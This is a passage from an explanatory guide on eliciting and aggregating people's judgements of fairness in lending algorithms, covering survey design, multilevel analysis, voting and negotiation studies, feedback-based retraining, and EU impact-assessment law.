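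Anchoring vignettes deal with differences in how people use a scale. They are short, fixed examples that everyone rates on the same scale as their own answer. Suppose Aya and Bruno both say that "10% unfairness is acceptable". The researcher then shows them three lenders, each with 100 applicants per group, and asks how unfair each lender is from 0% to 100%:

| Approvals in A and B | Gap | Aya's rating | Bruno's rating |
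|---|---|---|---|
| 52 and 48 | 4 points | 2% | 10% |
| 56 and 44 | 12 points | 6% | 30% |
| 60 and 40 | 20 points | 10% | 50% |

Aya's 10% corresponds to a gap of 20 points and Bruno's to a gap of four. So Aya would accept the original lender's 12-point gap and Bruno would reject it, though a researcher who had only their first answers would have recorded perfect agreement.

The method assumes that Aya uses the scale the same way for the examples as for her own limit, and that she and Bruno understand the examples the same way. If Bruno imagines B as a persecuted minority and Aya imagines two age groups, they are rating different situations. The ratings also do not show why Bruno gives higher numbers. He might use large numbers for everything, or he might consider a 12-point gap a serious injustice. Asking both of them how large the gap is, as well as how unfair it is, would help distinguish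 these explanations.

For thresholds, it is often simpler to drop the abstract scale, show participants a series of lenders with steadily larger gaps, and ask at which point they would object. Vignettes are more useful for questions that have no natural unit, such as how fair a model is overall.

### Five per cent of what?

Even people who use a scale identically can mean different things by the same threshold if they chose different metrics. For the lender, a limit of 5% would allow the following:

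| Metric | What a 5% limit allows |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A difference of five loans per 100 applicants |
| Equal opportunity | A gap as large as two of B's 40 creditworthy applicants |
| Counterfactual fairness | A different decision for ten of the 200 applicants if their group changed |
| Consistency | Ten applicants whose decisions are the opposite of all their neighbours', if everyone else matches theirs |

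The limit on counterfactual fairness is less strict than it sounds, because all ten of those applicants could belong to group B. The lender could then refuse one in ten people in B purely because of their group and still pass.

The agency in Kandul's experiment shows how far apart the metrics can be for one model. The published gap between white and Black job seekers is five points for accuracy, nine for equal opportunity, 21 for demographic parity and 23 for the share who get coaching and find a job. Someone with a 10% threshold would pass the model on two metrics and fail it on the other two. (The published rates for equal opportunity and demographic parity cannot both be right, because together they imply that the agency coached more white people who would not find a job than there were. A mix-up between predicted and true outcomes would explain this, and would change the gaps by only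 a point or two.)

Ratios are also difficult to use because their size depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. If a lender approves 90% of creditworthy people in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.89, which passes a minimum of 0.80. The same lender refuses 10% and 20%, and the ratio of those refusal rates is 0.50.

Researchers should therefore avoid averaging thresholds across metrics. They can instead apply each person's metric and threshold to the same set of, say, ten models and compare how many pass. If an average of six models meet a loan officer's criteria and three meet an applicant's, the applicants are stricter about this set, whichever metrics they chose. The result depends on the models in the set, so researchers should choose them before seeing anyone's answers.

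### A checklist for the pilot

A pilot should include every language and every role, and the researchers should decide beforehand what result would make them change the questionnaire.

| What can go wrong | Visible sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| People do not understand a metric | About half of the answers to true-or-false questions are wrong | Rewrite the explanation and add a practice example |
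| People apply their own idea of fairness | Their explanation of the rule describes a different one | Ask for their own rule first, then explain the given one |
| The list lacks an important option | Many people choose "a different rule" and give the same reason | Add that option |
| People answer without thinking | They want a lending model to use body weight, one of van Berkel's check questions | Shorten the task and set a rule for exclusions |
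| The display or order steers people | Two random halves see the same facts in different forms and answer differently | Use one form everywhere, or vary it at random in every country |
| The translation changes the meaning | People with equal total scores in two languages differ sharply on one question | Return the question to the translation team |
| The groups mean different things | Interviewees picture a minority in one country and an age group in another | Name suitable local groups and keep a neutral version |
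| People agree with everything | They accept both a statement and its opposite | Ask them to choose between the two |
| People use the scale differently | The same fixed example gets very different ratings | Use numbers of applicants, or add vignettes |
| The threshold does not express the person's view | It fails a model that the person has just called fair | Show them the conflict and let them revise either answer |

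## Analysing disagreement and acting on it

A study that covers several roles and countries will find disagreement within every group as well as between groups. The lender needs to measure both before it claims that "the French" or "loan officers" want something. It then has to decide what to do with a model that some people accept and others reject, and the rule it uses to combine their answers can determine that decision.

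### Between groups and within them

Suppose applicants and loan officers in several countries rate how unfair the lender's 12-point approval gap is, from 1 to 7. A multilevel model gives each source of variation its own term. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating from person $i$ in country $j$, and $R_{ij}$ is 1 for a loan officer and 0 for an applicant, then

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_{ij} + u_j + v_j R_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

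Here $\beta_0$ is the applicants' average rating in a typical country, and $\beta_1$ is the typical difference between officers' and applicants' ratings. The country term $u_j$ is how far the applicants' average in country $j$ is from $\beta_0$, and the interaction between role and country, $v_j$, is how far the officer–applicant difference in that country is from $\beta_1$. The remaining term, $e_{ij}$, is how far one person's rating is from the average for their role and country.

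A large interaction makes the average misleading:

| | Applicants | Loan officers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Japan | 4.4 | 4.2 | −0.2 |

On average, officers rate the gap 0.6 points lower than applicants do, but the difference is larger in France and smaller in Japan. A bank that relied on the average would underestimate conflict with its customers in France and overestimate it in Japan.

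Now take the applicants alone, and suppose their ratings have a variance of 0.2 between countries and 1.8 within them. Country then accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+1.8} = 10\%$$

An applicant's nationality is a poor predictor of their individual rating. Someone who guesses the overall average for every applicant will typically be off by 1.41 points, the square root of 2.0. Someone who guesses the average for each applicant's country will still typically be off by 1.34. Even if one country's average is one between-country standard deviation above the overall average and another's is one below it, the applicant from the first country will give the lower rating in about a third of random pairs.

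Country can affect the result of a vote even when it explains only a tenth of the variation in ratings. If applicants object to the gap whenever their rating is above the overall average, about 63% will object in the first country and 37% in the second, so a majority would reject the model in one country and accept it in the other.

The 10% may understate country's share because part of the variance within countries is noise from people answering the same question differently on different days. If researchers ask some participants again a few weeks later and find that 0.6 of the 1.8 comes from such changes, country accounts for 0.2 of the remaining total of 1.4, or 14%. The estimate is also imprecise when a study covers few countries. With only four, an estimated variance of 0.2 between countries is compatible with true values from about 0.06 to 2.8, so the share could be anywhere from 3%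 to 61%. With 20 countries, the range narrows to between 6% and 19%. A four-country study should therefore report each country's results and not rely on a single percentage.

Multilevel models also treat small samples with caution by pulling each country's average towards the overall one. The weight on the country's own data is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 1.8/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people from that country. With nine people the weight is 50%, so the model moves the country's average halfway to the overall average. With 385 people it is 98%. This prevents nine unusual Belgians from becoming a finding about Belgium, but it can also hide a small country that really is different.

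### Politics and race within one country

People within a country also differ in ways that a comparison of nationalities would miss. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with 1,193 people in the United States. One concerned an algorithm that recommends job candidates for interviews (598 people) and the other an algorithm that recommends defendants for release on bail (595). The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four descriptions of the algorithm. An "affirmative" algorithm favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar people, a "discriminatory" one favoured the historically privileged, and a "fair" one was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group. The fourth description gave no information about groups. Participants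 did not see the labels. They rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, how much they trusted it and whether they supported it.

People of all political leanings rated the fair algorithm highly and the discriminatory one poorly, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, participants who were more liberal trusted and supported it more. In bail decisions, non-white participants rated it higher than white participants did on all four measures. Gender made no significant difference in either experiment.

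After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, the type of algorithm accounted for 14% to 24% of the variation in ratings, while its interaction with politics (in hiring) or race (in bail) accounted for 2% to 3%. The smaller figures understate these splits, because only about a quarter of the participants saw the affirmative algorithm and a sharp division among them would be diluted across everyone else.

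Lima and colleagues analysed the hiring and bail experiments separately, so their results do not show that politics matters only in hiring or race only in bail. The bail results showed a similar political trend that was not statistically significant, and finding a significant result in one experiment but not in the other does not establish that the two differ.

The researchers trace the disagreement to beliefs about who is marginalised. They left the groups unnamed and afterwards asked participants which ones had come to mind. Racial minorities came up in 82% of answers, women or men in 23%, people on low incomes in 16% and LGBTQ+ people in 13%. Liberals were more likely to name most of these groups, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two parallel patterns. A direct test would check whether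 the people who named more groups also supported the affirmative algorithm.

Some participants first read two paragraphs about historical discrimination, but this had no significant effect on any rating. So a lender can't assume that a briefing on past discrimination will bring its customers' views closer together. It also can't report that "Americans" are lukewarm about giving extra loans to a disadvantaged group, because a middling average may combine people who strongly favour the idea with people who consider it another form of discrimination.

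### One hundred thresholds, three answers

Suppose the lender asks 70 applicants and 30 officials for the largest approval gap they would accept. Every applicant says 5 points and every official says 20. (The numbers are invented.) In this case all of the variation is between roles, so the analysis is easy, but the lender still has to choose one threshold for a model with a gap of 12 points:

| Rule | Threshold | Verdict on the 12-point gap |
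|---|---|---|
| Median of all 100 people | 5 points | fail |
| Mean of all 100 people | 9.5 points | fail |
| Mean of the two roles, weighted equally | 12.5 points | pass |

The participants' judgements are the same in every row. The pooled mean, (70 × 5 + 30 × 20)/100, weights all participants equally, while the last row gives each official more than twice the weight of an applicant. If officials have a share $w$ of the total weight, the threshold is $5 + 15w$, and the model passes once $w$ reaches 47%. Two of the three thresholds are values that no participant chose.

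In a pooled mean, each group's weight depends on how many of its members are recruited. A study with 47 officials and 53 applicants would pass the model, so a lender that wanted this result could invite more officials. A mean also gives participants a reason to exaggerate. If the 30 officials guess what is at stake and answer 30 points instead of 20, the pooled mean rises to 12.5 and the model passes. The median would stay at 5 because the officials' answers don't affect it, but this would be true even if they had noticed a serious problem with a 5-point limit.

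Giving each role equal weight might make sense if the lender wants to balance kinds of expertise, and giving each person equal weight might make sense if it regards everyone's interests as equally important. Giving applicants more weight is reasonable if they bear the consequences. The lender should choose its rule before it sees any answers. It should also report what verdict the other rules would have produced, so that readers can see whether the result depends on the choice of rule.

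### Votes and negotiations

The same problem arises when people vote on metrics. For *EARN Fairness*, 18 potential loan applicants without AI training each ranked their three favourite metrics out of eight. There are at least two obvious ways to count their rankings:

| Metric | First choices | Points (3 for a first choice, 2 for a second, 1 for a third) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 36 |
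| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 21 |
| Consistency | 5 | 23 |

Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first, and both metrics get full credit. Conditional statistical parity comes first under both rules. It also wins head to head, by 11 people to 6 against counterfactual fairness and by 12 to 6 against consistency, if a metric that someone left off their list counts as worse than those they included. But second place differs between the rules, so a lender using only two metrics would get a different pair from each.

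The vote also doesn't settle which features are legitimate or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Conditional statistical parity compares people who share a legitimate feature, and the study offered four: job, savings, employment and credit history. Two people who voted for the metric could disagree about all four. Participants' thresholds for differences between groups averaged 9.28% and ranged from 0% to 30%. If these thresholds were applied to approval rates, 14 of the 18 people would reject the lender's 12-point gap.

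The researchers then split people with similar preferences across teams of six and asked each team to agree unanimously on a metric. One person did not turn up, so the third team had five members. The first team eliminated unpopular metrics by majority vote until it was split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussion, it decided to use conditional statistical parity for the general check and counterfactual fairness to re-examine a case when somebody complained.

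In the second team, all members presented their choices and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. They eventually combined conditional statistical parity with both individual metrics, counterfactual fairness and consistency. One supporter of each side dominated the third team's debate. The team put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second, and required the group check to cover at least age and gender.

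All three teams reached agreement without help, which a vote among 18 people with such different preferences could not have achieved. The discussions also improved some people's understanding. One participant realised only in the team session how hard it would be to explain which applicants count as similar for consistency. The first team's complaints procedure is a useful idea that no questionnaire about metrics would have produced.

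The agreement is less complete than it looks. The researchers asked for unanimity, and the easiest way to reach it is to add a rival's metric to the list. The teams chose metrics but not thresholds, so they never had to decide what happens to a model that narrowly fails one metric and passes the other. The participants were also all potential applicants. In a mixed team, a loan officer who speaks with authority about defaults could dominate more easily than any of these participants did, and applicants might not want to criticise a bank in front of its staff. A lender could let each role meet separately first, collect written reasons before the discussion and record any objections that remain at the end.

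### Retraining the model on people's feedback

In another approach, which avoids metrics, people mark individual decisions as unfair and developers retrain the model on the corrected decisions. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, tested this with a credit model that combines many decision trees. In their first study, 58 people without a background in AI spent 20 minutes looking through the model's decisions on 1,000 applications and labelling as many as they liked. When someone called a refusal unfair, the researchers added the application to the training data as an approval, and vice versa. Participants could also change how much each feature should count.

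In the second study, the software retrained a separate copy of the model for each of 66 people. They could see its accuracy and fairness change after each piece of feedback, and could undo their last change. The researchers did not exclude people with AI experience, so some may not have been lay stakeholders. After both studies, the researchers also combined everyone's feedback into one model:

| | Study 1, before | Study 1, after | Study 2, before | Study 2, after |
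|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% to 66.1% | 69.9% | 68.0% to 69.2% |
| Approval ratio by gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Approval ratio by marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 to 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Approval ratio by age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.63 |

The ratio is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. The ranges cover different ways of using the feedback, such as including or ignoring the changes to feature weights.

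In the first study, feedback reduced accuracy only slightly and made approval rates slightly more equal, but every ratio stayed below 0.80. Gaps in the true positive rate shrank more. For marital status, the gap fell from 23 points to between 19 and 21. In the second study, approval rates by gender and age became less equal in the combined model. Participants did not see this because the software showed each of them only the effect of their own feedback. With changes to feature weights included, the gender ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.78, which would turn a pass under the four-fifths rule into a fail. The two studies used different training data, so the difference in results does not show that seeing the metrics made people's feedback worse. Changes as small as 0.01 may also be due to chance.

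Participants may have had a different idea of fairness from the one the researchers measured. When asked for their view of fairness in lending, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, and 25 chose avoiding disproportionate harm to protected groups. In the first study, people changed the weight of car ownership most often, usually lowering it, and many raised the weight of income. If they wanted the model to judge whether applicants could afford the loan, they might accept less equal approval rates as a side effect. Retraining builds people's judgements into the model but does not reveal what those judgements are.

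Combining the feedback also made the model less fair across age groups by one measure. For the second study, Taka and colleagues measured the average odds difference, which averages the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. For age, it fell by 5% to 7% on average in people's own copies of the model but rose by 13% to 24% in the combined one. One possible reason is that everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people labelled the same cases, sometimes in opposite ways. A lender that wants to use this method should give people different cases and test the combined model before adopting it.

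### Keeping several criteria

A lender can also refuse to merge the criteria. It asks developers for several models, tests each one against the criteria that participants chose, and publishes the results. For the 200 applicants, the candidates might be these:

| | Current model | Compromise | Equal approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and B | 56 and 44 | 52 and 47 | 50 and 50 |
| Gap in approval rates | 12 points | 5 points | 0 points |
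| Gap among creditworthy applicants | 0 points | 3 points | 13 points |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Loans to people who will default | 20 | 21 | 20 |

Only the compromise keeps both gaps within 5 points. It satisfies the 70 applicants, the 30 officials and anyone who applies equal opportunity with the same limit, but it makes three more mistakes. Averaging the thresholds would not have revealed it, because an average threshold can only be used to pass or fail the existing model.

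The compromise wrongly approves 15% of the applicants in A who would default and 25% of those in B, so someone who applies equalized odds with a 5-point limit will still accept only the current model. Somebody has to decide which criterion to relax, but the lender can now tell people exactly what they would lose under each option.

The law may rule out some compromises. A compromise that requires a lower cut-off for group B treats similar applicants differently because of their group. Lima and colleagues think their affirmative algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States, but that EU law, which takes more account of existing disadvantage, might allow something similar.

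The four approaches suit different situations. Voting is quick and works for thousands of people, but they can only choose among options somebody has already written. Negotiation can produce new options, but it is slow, and *EARN Fairness* leaves open how to extend it beyond small groups. Retraining suits people who can judge cases more easily than rules. For a decision as important as who gets a loan, it makes sense to use negotiation to develop the criteria, keep several of them, and hold a vote only on models that developers can build.

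### What people think and what the lender should do

Suppose 58% of applicants accept the 12-point gap. Before treating this as a reason to keep the model, the lender needs an argument for following what most applicants think. The evidence it should collect depends on that argument.

A survey of fairness judgements that serves one purpose may be useless for another. If people's judgements matter because they know something that developers do not, the number of people who share a judgement is almost irrelevant. The participant in the child welfare study who explained why older children might be reported more often was pointing to a possible flaw in the data, and one such person is enough if they are right. If judgements matter because people have a right to influence decisions about their own lives, the lender has to hear from its applicants on fair terms, and even a perfect survey of the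 general public would be no substitute. If the lender only wants to avoid complaints, it needs to know what people will do as well as what they think.

The most obvious objection to relying on what people think is that they may be prejudiced, and a majority might accept a gap between groups because it harms one they dislike. The evidence is mixed. Lima and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum rejected an algorithm that favoured privileged groups, although some may have hidden their real views. In Taka and colleagues' first study, about a quarter of participants gave feedback that made approval rates by gender less equal, but this could reflect a concern with affordability. Experts can be prejudiced too, so the objection does not show that experts should decide alone.

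One answer is to let participants tighten the legal protections but not loosen them. Applicants could then lower a 10-point limit to 5 but not raise it to 30. This blocks the worst results, but it is not fully neutral, because tightening one protection can loosen another. Reducing the gap in approval rates from 12 points to zero, for example, opened a 13-point gap among creditworthy applicants. The lender also has to examine people's reasons, and should give no weight to an argument that depends on a false or hostile belief about a group.

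Majorities can also outvote the people most at risk, even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants on a panel belong to group A and 20 to group B. If 70% of A and 10% of B accept the gap, 58 people accept it and the model passes, even though 18 of the 20 people it disadvantages object. Publishing the results for each group would at least expose this. Giving B a veto would prevent it, but would also let 11 people, a majority of B, block a model that helps everyone else, and the lender would have to decide which groups deserve a veto. Lima and colleagues' findings suggest that this choice would also be disputed, since people disagree about who is marginalised. A milder rule would require the lender to suspend the decision, investigate the reasons for the objections and publish a reply whenever most members of any affected group object.

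A third objection is that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without giving anyone power over it. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, interviewed computer scientists and social scientists and held a survey and workshops with lay people, including members of groups that AI systems often disadvantage. They argue that experts and lay people can negotiate a shared view of fairness only if the balance of power between them changes. They cite a scale with four levels of participation:

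| Level | What participants can do | What this could mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Improve how people experience the system | Applicants comment on the refusal letter |
| Inclusion | Have their values built into the design | Developers use the applicants' threshold |
| Collaboration | Decide on the system's features | Applicants help choose the final model |
| Ownership | Take part throughout and decide what the system is for | Applicants can decide that there should be no model |

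Gibin and colleagues use the term "participation washing" for the risk that organisations invite people in while keeping all the power. Who gets invited also matters. In its analysis *AI Omnibus* (2026), the civil-society organisation ECNL complains that the European Commission mainly invited companies to its meetings when preparing changes to the EU's AI law, and left out groups that represent the public.

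This is an argument against empty consultation, but some consultation at the lowest level is still worthwhile. For example, applicants who can only comment on a refusal letter may make it clearer. The lender should say beforehand what participants can change, who will make the final decision and by when it will answer them. It should not describe the model as "approved by applicants" if they could not reject it. Participants in the studies by Luo, Taka and their colleagues had no power over any real lender, so the studies show that people can make such judgements, but not that anyone will act on them.

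### What the law requires

The closest legal counterpart to such a study is the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. Certain organisations must carry it out before they start using a high-risk AI system. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, such as the lender. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

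None of this obliges the lender to consult those people when it completes the assessment. According to a recital, organisations could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but a recital is an introductory passage that helps to interpret the law and creates no duties of its own.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It kept the assessment but changed how it relates to the data protection impact assessment, which organisations already have to conduct when they process personal data in risky ways. The original text, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), provided that the new assessment "shall complement" the older one. Organisations may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the new one. The EU's AI Office already had to produce a template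 questionnaire for the new assessment, and the template must now allow for these cross-references where relevant. Neither change adds a duty to consult.

Campaigners disagree about how much this matters. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that reduces the assessment to data protection risks. ECNL, which recommended cross-references in its own guide, is less worried and points out that organisations must still assess the effect on fundamental rights. In the lender's case, a data protection assessment might establish that the model uses applicants' data securely without mentioning that it approves 56% of one group and 44% of another.

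The older assessment, required by Article 35 of the EU's data protection regulation, comes closer to requiring consultation. Organisations must seek the views of the people whose data they process, or of their representatives, "where appropriate" and without harming commercial interests or security. This duty has a large exception, and it concerns how an organisation processes data, not which fairness metric it should use. Changes to the regulation were still under negotiation in May 2026, according to ECNL. In the United States, credit law entitles refused applicants to reasons but does not require a lender to consult them about its model.

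The EU duty does not apply yet either. High-risk rules for systems like the lender's were due to start on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but the Omnibus postponed them. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing trade association Leaseurope, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and confirms that credit assessment counts as high-risk. According to ECNL, systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless somebody modifies them substantially, so a lender that keeps an old model might avoid the assessment for years.

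Once the duty applies, the lender will have to report its results to the national authority that supervises AI products. It can't satisfy the authority with a survey alone, because high public approval does not show that a model respects anyone's rights. But the assessment has to identify which groups the model could harm and how, and interviews with refused applicants are one of the few ways to find harms the lender has not thought of.
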